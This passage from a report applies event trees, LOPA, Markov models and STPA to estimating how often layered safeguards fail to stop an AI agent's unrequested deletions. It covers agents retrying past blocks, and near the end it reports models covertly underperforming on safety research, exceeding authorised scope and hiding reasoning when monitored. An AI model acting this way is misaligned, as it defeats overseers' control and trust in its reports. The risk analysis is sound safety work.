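| Do they share... | How this could defeat more than one safeguard | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| a model? | The judge runs on the agent's own model and overlooks the same danger | Run the judge on the agent's past mistakes, and compare it with a judge on another model |
| a prompt? | Two judges have the same written policy, which doesn't mention overwriting files | Include dangerous actions that the policy leaves out |
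| context? | The judge and the reviewer both believe the agent's description, "remove temporary files" | Attach false descriptions to test deletions |
| a credential? | The agent's credential can delete the backups or edit the gate's rules | Attempt both in an isolated copy of the systems |
| a vendor? | An outage or a model update affects two judges on the same day | Cut off the vendor's service in a test, and log the model version on every call |
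| a reviewer? | The person who approves changes also leads restorations, and is away | Hold a restoration drill without that person |
| a deadline? | Staff switch off the gate and the approval step in the same week | Look for changes to several safeguards' settings at about the same time |

The right response to a "yes" depends on the cause. The company can give the backups a separate credential and train a second person to restore data. Failures that come from a shared model are harder to eliminate. Bensalem and colleagues warn that one model's systematic failure can make every layer that uses it fail, and that different models will still share some failures because they learn from much of the same data. For these failures, the company has to test the safeguards on the same actions and use the measured conditional failure probability in the event tree.

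## Calculating the result and deciding what to change

Once every branch of the event tree has a conditional failure probability, the analyst can calculate how often each accident sequence will occur. The calculation works as in the fire example, with the conditions written out:

$$F = f \times P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) \times P(s_4 \mid s_1, s_2, s_3).$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of the initiating event, $s_1$ is whether the first safeguard worked or failed, $s_2$ is whether the second did, and so on. Jahanian (2025) warns in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* that event trees require the safeguards to be independent, but using conditional probabilities removes that requirement.

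### Two designs that look equally safe

The example deployment has a rule gate followed by a model judge running on Claude Opus. Suppose the company is considering replacing the gate with another judge running on Claude Haiku. The reviewer would still approve 30 per cent of the dangerous actions that get through, and the backup would still fail 5 per cent of the time.

An escalation again counts as a failure. Yang lists escalations separately from the dangerous actions that each check allowed. Adding the two gives 78 failures out of 560 for the rule gate (75 + 3), 61 for Opus (59 + 2) and 76 for Haiku (59 + 17).

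Opus failed on 7 of the 78 actions that the gate had not blocked. The five sequences in the event tree then have these frequencies.

| Sequence | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 10 × 482/560 | 8.607 |
| Gate fails, Opus blocks | 10 × 78/560 × 71/78 | 1.268 |
| Both fail, reviewer rejects | 10 × 78/560 × 7/78 × 0.70 | 0.0875 |
| Reviewer fails too, backup works | 10 × 78/560 × 7/78 × 0.30 × 0.95 | 0.0356 |
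| All four fail | 10 × 78/560 × 7/78 × 0.30 × 0.05 | 0.0019 |

The frequencies add up to ten a year, as they should. Haiku and Opus both failed on 35 actions, and the same calculation gives a very different result for the two judges.

| Unrestored deletions | Rule gate and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that the two checks fail independently | 0.0023 a year (one in about 440 years) | 0.0022 a year (one in about 450 years) |
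| Using the failures that Yang observed | 0.0019 a year (one in 533 years) | 0.0094 a year (one in 107 years) |
| The same, if each deletion also destroys the backup | 0.0375 a year (one in 27 years) | 0.1875 a year (one in 5 years) |

An analyst who assumed independence would see no reason to prefer either design, although the design with two judges allows five times as many unrestored deletions as the other. The same assumption appears in published models of agent risk. Karim and colleagues, for example, treat the main terms in their formula as independent and leave correlation as an extension.

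In the last row, the backup copies are stored where the same command can delete them, as in at least one real incident. The backup's conditional failure probability is then 1, which raises the result for the gate and Opus twentyfold. Backup location matters more than the choice between the two designs. Two overlapping judges with a separate backup would lose data a quarter as often as the better pair of checks with a backup the agent can delete.

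With a separate backup, the chance of at least one unrestored deletion in ten years is about 2 per cent for the gate and Opus, and about 9 per cent for the two judges. If deletions also destroy the backup, the chance for the gate and Opus is about 31 per cent.

### How uncertain the answer is

The figure of 533 years is much more precise than the data behind it. Seven joint failures in 560 tests give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent for the share of dangerous actions that get past both the gate and Opus. The initiating frequency of ten a year is an assumption that could easily be ten times too high or too low. The table changes one input at a time for the gate and Opus.

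| Input | Range | Unrestored deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 1 to 100 a year | one in 5,300 years to one in 53 |
| Dangerous actions that pass the gate and Opus | 0.5% to 2.6% | one in 1,300 years to one in 260 |
| Reviewer's failure rate | 30% to 95% | one in 533 years to one in 168 |
| Backup's failure rate, after 1 failure in 20 drills | 0.13% to 25% | one in 21,000 years to one in 107 |

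Multiplying all the worst values together would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at the same time. If the errors in the first two inputs are unrelated and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the analyst can combine them like this:

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 10)^2 + (\ln 2.25)^2} \approx 11.5.$$

The factor of 10 is the uncertainty in the initiating frequency. The factor of 2.25 comes from the interval for joint failures, which extends from about 2.25 times below its middle value to 2.25 times above it. The true frequency could therefore be about 11.5 times higher or lower than the estimate, or between once in 46 years and once in 6,100 years.

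Even a perfect measurement of the joint failures would only reduce the factor from 11.5 to 10. The company would learn more by counting how often its agent proposes an unrequested deletion than by testing the checks on thousands more actions. If it counted ten proposals in a year, the interval for the initiating frequency would shrink from a hundredfold range to less than fourfold.

When the inputs have probability distributions that are harder to work with, analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. Murray and colleagues do this using experts' estimates of the most likely value and range for each input. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to record how sensitive each estimate is to changes in its critical assumptions. In the example, that record would show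 that the result depends heavily on a number the company invented.

The comparison between the two designs is much more certain than either figure alone. Both receive the same proposals and rely on the same backup, so errors in those inputs affect both results equally. The interval for the two judges' joint failures is 4.4 to 8.6 per cent, entirely above the 0.5 to 2.6 per cent for the gate and Opus. The fivefold difference depends on the reviewer being equally good at catching what each pair missed, and on the agent's mistakes resembling Yang's test actions. On the external test set, the gate gave no clear advantage over a second judge.

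### Which safeguard matters most

An importance measure shows how much the result depends on one part of the system. A report for the NRC defines two that are easy to calculate from an event tree. *Risk achievement worth* is how much the risk rises if a safeguard always fails, which helps analysts decide which safeguards to maintain most carefully. *Risk reduction worth* is how much the risk falls if the safeguard always works, which helps them decide what to improve.

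The table gives both for the gate and Opus with a separate backup. The last column adds the fault described earlier, in which 1 in 20 proposals bypasses the automated checks and the reviewer.

| Safeguard changed | Always fails | Always works | Always works, but 1 in 20 proposals bypasses the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0019 a year | 0.0019 | 0.0268 |
| Rule gate | 0.0163 (9 times higher) | 0 | 0.0250 |
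| Opus | 0.0209 (11 times higher) | 0 | 0.0250 |
| Reviewer | 0.0063 (3 times higher) | 0 | 0.0250 |
| Backup | 0.0375 (20 times higher) | 0 | 0 |

By the first measure, the backup matters most and the reviewer least. The second measure can't rank the safeguards in the original tree, because all four have to fail before data is lost, so a perfect version of any one would prevent every loss. Halving any one failure rate would also halve the result. The second measure becomes useful when there is more than one route to the unsafe state. With the bypass, a perfect gate, judge or reviewer would reduce losses by only 7 per cent, while closing the bypass would reduce them by 93 per cent.

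This is one reason to calculate more than one measure. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a 2000 letter from an advisory committee, also points out that different measures give different insights and that an expert panel makes the final classification of a plant's equipment.

No safeguard can be perfect, so the company should also calculate the effect of realistic changes. Suppose it starts with the gate, Opus and a backup that every deletion destroys.

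| Change | Unrestored deletions |
|---|---|
| None | one in 27 years |
| Halve the reviewer's failure rate, from 30% to 15% | one in 53 years |
| Add three more judges (2 of 560 actions got past all five checks) | one in 93 years |
| Move the backup out of the agent's reach | one in 533 years |

Moving the backup helps by far the most, and it interrupts no harmless work. It wouldn't reduce the number of deletions that run, so the company would still have an interruption of up to four hours about once in 28 years. If the backup is already separate, the priority is to keep it that way and to look for ways around the checks.

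### The cost of needless stops

Each added check also stops some harmless tasks, since one false alarm is enough to stop a task. The calculation so far leaves this out, so it would always favour adding another check. In Yang's tests, Opus raised false alarms on 16 of 379 harmless actions and Haiku on 18. The rule gate raised 17 on 246 harmless actions from two of the three test sets, and Opus also flagged at most one of those 17 actions.

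At those rates, the safer design, which combines the gate and Opus, would needlessly stop about 1,100 of the company's 9,990 harmless tasks a year. The two judges would stop between 470 and 900, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

To compare them, the company needs to know the cost of each end state. Jahanian multiplies each outcome's frequency by its severity, which can be an amount of money, and adds up the results. The calculations below use invented costs of $20 in staff time for a needless stop, $50,000 for an interruption while staff restore the data, and $1 million for a deletion that isn't restored.

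| Expected cost per year | Rule gate and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | $22,000 | $9,400 to $18,000 |
| Interruptions | $1,800 | $8,900 |
| Unrestored deletions | $1,900 | $9,400 |
| Total | $25,700 | $27,700 to $36,300 |

The gate and Opus cost less, but false alarms account for 86 per cent of that cost. If a needless stop cost $40, the gate and Opus would cost about $47,700 and the two judges between $37,100 and $54,300, so either design could be cheaper. Real false-alarm rates may be much lower, because Yang's harmless actions include some deliberately made difficult. The company should count false alarms on its own tasks before giving up the gate.

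The right balance also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assigns a penalty of 1 to escalating a safe action and 50 to allowing one that deserved a block. In its test set, 31 of 125 actions deserved a block, and escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. In the example deployment, only 10 in 10,000 actions deserve a block. If a needless stop also carries a penalty of 1, the gate and Opus would avoid about 494 units by stopping nearly all ten, but their false alarms would add 1,100. The checks would reduce the total penalty only if the penalty for a missed danger were more than about 111 times that for a false alarm. The reviewer and the backup would raise that threshold further, since they prevent most of the losses even without automated checks.

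If a company escalated suspicious actions to a reviewer instead of blocking them, false alarms would use up the reviewer's attention. The same paper simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the guard escalated every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting escalated 64 per cent of actions and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. These results depend on the assumed pattern of fatigue, which the paper did not measure in people.

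### A quicker method

Many companies won't have joint test results, and a full event tree takes time. Chemical engineers often use a simpler method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA). *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the method as a way to approximate the risk of one cause and one consequence at a time, using estimates rounded to a power of ten. The analyst multiplies how often the initiating event occurs by the failure probability of each layer, then compares the result with the company's target.

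The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, so LOPA has strict rules about which safeguards count. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group published *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which sets out three conditions a layer has to meet.

- **Effective.** It can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. An alarm alone doesn't qualify, because somebody still has to respond.
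- **Independent.** It shares nothing with another layer or with the initiating event. If two layers use the same sensor, valve or operator, the simplest form of LOPA counts them as one.
- **Auditable.** The company can check that the layer still works, with realistic tests where necessary, and keeps the records.

The simplest approach in the guidance also cautiously assumes that a person whose mistake starts the sequence won't respond correctly to a later alarm. By analogy, a judge that runs on the agent's own model should get no credit for catching the agent's mistakes until tests show that it catches them.

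In the example deployment, the gate, Opus and the backup each fail about 1 time in 10. The reviewer gets no credit because nobody has measured how often the reviewer fails. LOPA then gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 unrestored deletions a year, or one every 100 years. For the design with Haiku and Opus, a careful analyst would count the two judges as a single layer, which gives one every 10 years. These estimates are about 5 and 11 times as pessimistic as the full calculation, but they rank the designs correctly.

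A stricter analyst would count the gate and Opus as one layer too, because both depend on the harness. The guidance allows a more detailed form of LOPA that requires only "sufficient" independence, provided the analyst has examined how each part can fail. When layers share parts, Jahanian recommends a fault tree for preventive systems. For systems that limit harm after an accident, Jahanian lists every combination of working and failed subsystems, which comes to 1,024 combinations for a road tunnel with ten subsystems.

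*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applies LOPA to a self-driving factory vehicle. In one scenario, a navigation error occurs once in ten years, and four layers of protection can prevent it from causing a collision.

| Layer | Failure probability | Possible dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own anomaly detection | 0.1 | May share training data with the main AI |
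| Operator's remote override | 0.1 | Needs an alert operator |
| Separate laser-based collision avoidance | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | 0.1 | Also needs an operator |

The product is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But if the anomaly detection tends to fail along with the main AI, it can't be counted as a layer, and the result only just meets the target. If, in addition, the same operator has to use both the override and the emergency stop, those two layers count as one, and the result misses the target by a factor of ten. Chambers calls the worksheet conceptual and concludes that analysts can't assume the layers are independent.

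### What to compare the result with

Whether one unrestored deletion in 533 years is rare enough depends on a target, which has to be set separately from the calculation. Nuclear regulators have the longest experience of setting such targets. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. The United States and Japan aim for no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years, one in 100,000 is a common benchmark, and the Netherlands sets a limit of one in a million. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no numerical criteria.

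Some targets apply to a single safety system instead of the whole plant. Canada and Romania require safety systems to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The gate and Opus together fail about 12 times in 1,000, so they would not meet that standard.

These targets reflect the harm a reactor can do. Aviation is stricter. Murray and colleagues cite the US requirement that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A company's lost database is usually a financial harm, and the UK guidance in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* notes that there is no national framework for judging that kind of risk, so the company has to set its own limit. If the database held hospital records, a limit based only on the company's losses would be too lenient.

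AI has no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers of advanced AI model their risks and that regulators compare the results with thresholds set in advance, but they deliberately leave the level to policymakers. Murray and colleagues suggest a useful way to express risk, as the probability that annual damage will exceed a stated amount. Both papers concern general-purpose AI, and there seems to be no accepted target for how often a company's agent may cause lasting damage.

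Suppose the company decides to tolerate one unrestored deletion in 100 years. With a separate backup, the central estimates for both designs meet this target. But the initiating frequency and the joint failures are uncertain, so there is about a 9 per cent chance that the true frequency is above the target with the gate and Opus, and nearly a 50 per cent chance with the two judges. The company therefore also has to decide how confident it needs to be that a design meets the target.

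The right target also depends on whose risk it covers. If 1,000 companies ran identical deployments with the gate and Opus, they would together have almost two unrestored deletions a year. Each company might accept its own risk, but a regulator or a vendor that supplied them all might not accept the combined risk.

Some requirements don't need a probability. All five industries that Touzet and colleagues examined supplement probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for the events that society considers unacceptable. The company could likewise require that the agent's credential never be able to delete the backup copies, and refuse to run the agent if a test shows that the credential can delete them.

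A rule limiting changes can also help when nobody agrees on an absolute target. Gordon and colleagues report that Hungary allows no change to a nuclear plant that increases the risk. Under a similar rule, the company would have to recalculate the whole sequence before replacing a safeguard. The full calculation shows that replacing the rule gate with Haiku would lead to five times as many unrestored deletions, so the rule would forbid it, even though Haiku had slightly fewer failures in separate tests (76 rather than 78).

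## Modelling agents that retry, accumulate risk or respond to safeguards

The event tree for the example deployment assumes that the agent stops trying once a safeguard blocks it. If the agent proposes the deletion again in a different form, the safeguards have to stop it a second time, and the tree has no branch for that. A fixed tree also can't easily represent harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps, events whose timing or order varies, or agents that behave differently because a safeguard is present.

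Reactor analysts face some of the same problems. Brinkman, Jeon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Challenges and Opportunities to Implement Advanced Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) Approaches* that event trees and fault trees are static, with little room for timing. An analyst can build a deadline into a success criterion, as with the backup's four-hour limit. It is harder to represent events that change order or repeat, such as a safety valve that opens and closes many times during one accident.

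The order of an agent's actions can matter just as much. If the agent deletes a database and then turns off the nightly backup, staff can restore all but the last day's records. If it turns off the backup and deletes the database a month later, they can restore only month-old data.

### Repeated attempts

In the example deployment, 1.25 per cent of dangerous proposals get past both the rule gate and the model judge. If the agent makes up to five attempts, and each has the same independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

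$$1 - (1 - 0.0125)^5 = 0.061,$$

or about 6 per cent. The reviewer would then see 0.61 dangerous requests a year instead of 0.125.

Suppose the agent also tries again after the reviewer rejects a request. Each attempt leads to a deletion with probability 0.0125 × 0.30 = 0.00375, and five attempts raise this to 0.019. Unrestored deletions increase from one in 533 years to one in 107. The design with two overlapping judges had the same rate without retries, so five attempts would cancel the benefit of choosing the better pair of checks.

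Repeated attempts to pass a safeguard are not independent in practice. A rule gate returns the same result for the same command, so an agent gains almost nothing by repeating it. An agent that changes the command may become more likely to pass with each attempt, especially if the block came with an explanation. The explanation can help the agent find a safe alternative, but it also indicates what triggered the block. A reviewer may become suspicious of a repeated request, or may approve it just to stop the requests.

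| How the five attempts are related | Chance that at least one passes both checks |
|---|---|
| Both checks repeat their first verdicts | 1.25% |
| Each attempt has an independent 1.25% chance | 6.1% |
| Each attempt is twice as likely to pass as the one before | 34% |

The doubling in the last row is invented. If every attempt has a 1.25 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes can't exceed 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 per cent, however the attempts are related. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case for an agent that doesn't improve. But with several safeguards in a row, the same assumption usually makes the system look safer than it is.

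How often an agent retries depends partly on its training. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model could continue a task without asking the user for permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Upgrading an agent might therefore increase retries as well as improve its work.

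The company can measure retries by running the agent in an isolated copy of the company's systems and letting it continue after a block. It should record how often the agent tries again and how often the second attempt gets through.

### Using states instead of branches

A tree that allowed five attempts would need 485 sequences, because each attempt can stop in three places (the gate, the judge or the reviewer) and each stop can lead to another attempt. A Markov model is much smaller. It describes a system that moves between a limited number of states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. An absorbing state is one that the system can't leave.

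The retry problem needs only three states: "deletion proposed", "task closed" and "data deleted". The last two are absorbing. Let $q$ be the probability that an attempt leads to a deletion, and $r$ the probability that the agent tries again after a stop. The probability $x$ that the data is eventually deleted is

$$x = q + (1-q)\,r\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{q}{1-(1-q)r}.$$

In the first equation, the deletion either runs on this attempt or, after a stop and a retry, has the same chance of running as before. The results below are for $q$ = 0.00375, ten initiating events a year and a backup that fails 5 per cent of the time.

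| Chance of trying again after a stop | Average attempts | Chance that the deletion eventually runs | Unrestored deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.4% | one in 533 years |
| 50% | 2 | 0.7% | one in 268 years |
| 80% | 5 | 1.8% | one in 108 years |
| 99% | 73 | 27% | one in 7 years |
| 100% | 267 | 100% | one in 2 years |

An agent that always retries will eventually delete the data unless the checks are perfect or somebody intervenes. If the agent retries after 80 per cent of stops, halving $q$ would halve the number of deletions, while closing the task after the first stop would reduce it to a fifth.

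The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of succeeding on its fifth attempt as on its first. If tests show otherwise, the analyst can add states such as "stopped once" and "stopped twice", each with its own probabilities. Each added state needs its own data, but few runs may reach the later ones.

Karim and colleagues use a Markov model to measure how much a set of controls achieves. Their system can be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic, and the catastrophic state is absorbing. They define control effectiveness as

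$$K = \frac{\text{probability of catastrophe without the controls}}{\text{probability of catastrophe with the controls}},$$

with both probabilities covering the same period. A value of 1 means that the controls make no difference.

In two simulated cases, each covering 0.75 seconds, $K$ was 1.527 for a warehouse robot and 1.339 for a banking agent. With controls, the robot still had a 50.6 per cent chance of catastrophe, which implies about 77 per cent without them. The banking agent had a 22.3 per cent chance with controls, which implies about 30 per cent without them. The controls removed only about a third of the robot's risk and a quarter of the banking agent's.

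Karim and colleagues used default values that they had not calibrated against data, so the three decimal places mean little. A period of three-quarters of a second is also more useful for a robot about to collide with something than for an agent that processes loan documents.

The value of $K$ can change with how often the agent retries, even when the controls stay the same. In the example deployment, the rule gate and the judge together reduce the chance of a deletion by a factor of 80 if the agent makes only one attempt, 37 if it retries 80 per cent of the time, and 3.6 if it retries 99 per cent of the time. A vendor that advertises such a ratio should also state the period and the number of attempts.

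### Harm that builds up over several steps

An agent asked to summarise customer feedback might read customers' emails, save some details in a file and send the team a summary that includes the raw data. A check that considers each step separately could allow every step, even though together they leak personal information. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this safety drift and try to predict it with a Markov model.

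Each state in the model records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and how far its actions are reversible (three levels), giving 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. The first two values can only go up, because later actions can't undo earlier access or tool use. Twelve rules sort the states into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, a state counts as violated if the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible. "Violated" is absorbing, meaning the agent can't leave it, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

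Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment and recorded 357 complete runs. They used 285 of these to estimate how often the agent moved from one risk level to another in a single step.

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | none seen | none seen |
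| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

The chance of a violation over several steps follows from the table. An agent that starts at "mild" can violate on the first step, stay at "mild" and violate on the second, or move to "elevated" and violate from there on the second step. The probability of a violation within two steps is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24 per cent. Within five steps it is 46 per cent.

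The five-step risk from "critical" is oddly low, at 30 per cent, because the table combines very different kinds of task. "Mild" states came mostly from research and communication tasks, which all ended in violations, while "critical" states came from every kind. With a separate table for each kind of task, the five-step risk from "mild" was 85 per cent in communication tasks, and the risk from any state was below 5 per cent in system administration and debugging. Analysts make the same mistake when they pool different kinds of initiating event in one event tree.

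Dhodapkar and Pishori also calculate that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. They get this result because the model has no absorbing state for a finished task, so an agent can only continue until something goes wrong. In practice, 86 of the 90 real system administration runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori recommend using the risk over a limited number of steps instead.

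They then built a monitor that raises an alarm when this risk passes a threshold, and tested it on the other 72 runs.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model that judges each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

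The monitor gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. The test included only 38 violating and 34 safe runs, so the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 83 to 99 per cent for the detection rate and 5 to 27 per cent for the false-alarm rate.

The type of task may explain most of this success. Of the 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, regardless of what the agent did, would have detected 97 per cent of violations with false alarms on 12 per cent of safe runs, which is almost exactly the monitor's result. A better test would use tasks of the same type, about half of which end in violations.

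The comparison with the language models is also uneven. The rules that define the monitor's states also determine which runs count as violations, and the language models didn't have those rules. The rules cover which tools the agent used but not what it sent, so an agent that removed every name from an email before sending it could still count as having leaked data.

The Markov assumption held only approximately. A model that used only the current state predicted the next one correctly 75 per cent of the time, and adding the two previous states raised this to 84 per cent. A statistical test rejected the assumption, although a monitor that also used one earlier state performed no better.

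A similar model could track how much data the operations agent has deleted during a task. A rule gate that lets the agent delete up to 100 files at a time would allow 50 deletions of 100 files in a row. A running total would show that the agent had deleted 5,000 files.

### How much warning a model can give

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which describes a monitor formerly called Pro2Guard, gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is safe at first and becomes dangerous only with time. A rule that checks only for the violation would react only after the ten minutes were over.

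In this method, an expert writes yes-or-no questions that describe the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The system then counts how often past runs moved from one combination of answers to another. While the robot works, the system uses these counts in probabilistic model checking to calculate the chance that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. If the chance falls below a threshold, the system stops the robot or adds a warning to its instructions.

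Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini.

| Response when the chance of staying safe is too low | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe runs by stopping most runs before completion, with about 87 per cent ending neither unsafe nor complete. Warning the agent looks like a better compromise, but it depends on the agent responding sensibly. A company whose agent can delete a database might warn the agent about minor risks and stop it for serious ones.

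In a driving simulator, the monitor warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds in advance, but at that setting it also raised false alarms in every safe scenario. At the only tested setting without false alarms, average warning times in seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds. A hundredth of a second is too short for a human reviewer to act, so the shortest warnings matter at least as much as the longest.

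Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95 per cent confident that the household models' probabilities were within ten percentage points of the truth. Even that guarantee holds only if the yes-or-no questions cover everything relevant. For example, if no question asked whether the pot still had water in it, more runs wouldn't correct the omission.

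Brinkman and colleagues report similar drawbacks for dynamic methods in nuclear safety, which simulate how an accident develops over time. These methods need data that ordinary analyses don't, can require too much computing to model a whole plant, and lack agreed standards. Brinkman and colleagues regard them as a complement to event trees, useful for checking a tree's assumptions or studying a particular problem.

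### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment on program versions with Knight, makes the more basic objection that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, because the components interact in ways nobody controlled. An analyst who draws a chain of failures will tend to look for failures and overlook these accidents.

Suppose a ticket asks the operations agent to delete an old folder, but a colleague moves a live database into the folder after the ticket is written. The agent follows the ticket, the gate and the judge find that the request is authorised, and the reviewer confirms that the ticket is genuine. The database is deleted even though everyone followed the procedure. The example's event tree doesn't include this sequence, because the tree's initiating event is an *unrequested* deletion.

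Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such cases. The analyst treats the deployment as a set of human or software controllers that give commands and receive feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to AI and points out that a system may operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a four-stage analysis. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, maps who controls what, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out why somebody might give them. In the third stage, the analyst asks what happens if each command is missing, is given in the wrong circumstances, comes at the wrong time or lasts for the wrong length of time. The table applies these questions to the reviewer's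 approval of a deletion.

| Problem with the approval | Possible consequence | Change to the event tree analysis |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | Old files fill the disk and the database stops | A new end state, "outage", with its own tree |
| It is wrong in the circumstances | The agent deletes a requested folder that a database now uses | A new initiating event |
| It comes too early | The agent deletes the old copy of a database before the new copy is complete | A new initiating event |
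| It lasts too long | An "always allow" permission lets through a later deletion | A new heading, "Does the request reach the reviewer?" |

All four problems can therefore change the event tree analysis. The best reply to Leveson's objection is that analysts can use STPA to find the missing events and headings, then use the event tree to estimate how much they matter. Once the company knows about outdated tickets, for example, it can count them and require a final check of the folder's contents.

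Mylius applied STPA to a scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research and wants to prevent the agent from leaking sensitive code. Mylius found causes of failure that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not made explicit. In one, the team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of commercial pressure to finish the research. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails, and nobody can check whether it worked. The earlier argument was only a sketch, so the comparison doesn't show that STPA would outperform another systematic method, and Mylius doesn't claim that it would.

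A small team can carry out STPA. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Translating STPA's results into a tree doesn't work for feedback loops. Suppose complaints about needless stops lead staff to loosen the rule gate, a near miss leads them to tighten it, and the complaints begin again. The gate's failure rate keeps changing, but the tree has a single value for it. The analyst can recalculate the tree after each change, but the tree won't predict the next change. Commercial pressure is also difficult to represent in a tree, because it can weaken several safeguards at once and has no obvious probability.

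STPA can also turn a hazard into a rule. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. For the example deployment, this could mean that nobody may upgrade the agent until the gate and the judge have passed a new test. Such a rule is useful without a number, but the company can't use STPA to estimate whether it would prevent one loss in ten years or one in a thousand years. Karim and colleagues make the same criticism.

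### Behaviour that depends on the situation

The failure rates in an event tree may also depend on how the agent interprets its situation. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without telling the user. Its researchers took identical code and changed only the names, comments and documentation to make a task look like either safety research or research to make models more capable. Astra completed 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

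The gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when the researchers excluded every run in which the model's written reasoning expressed an ethical doubt, even briefly. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing the research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it has not found the exact cause.

The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that asking the model to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger. An instruction intended as a safeguard can therefore make behaviour worse. The experiment measured how much research work the model completed, not whether it deleted data, but the result is a good reason to test a new instruction before relying on it.

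Explicit instructions can also help keep an agent within its task. The UK's AISI tested whether Astra would go beyond its authorised task in simulated cybersecurity work. Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that this behaviour fell substantially when the researchers stated that anything not listed was out of scope. A single rate for how often Astra exceeds its task would therefore be misleading without the wording of the instructions.

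Monitoring can also change an agent's behaviour. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less visible reasoning when OpenAI told it that its reasoning was being monitored. A judge that relies on this reasoning might then miss dangerous actions more often than it did in tests where the agent didn't know about the judge. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. The count alone isn't enough to tell whether Astra behaved better or the warnings became less reliable.

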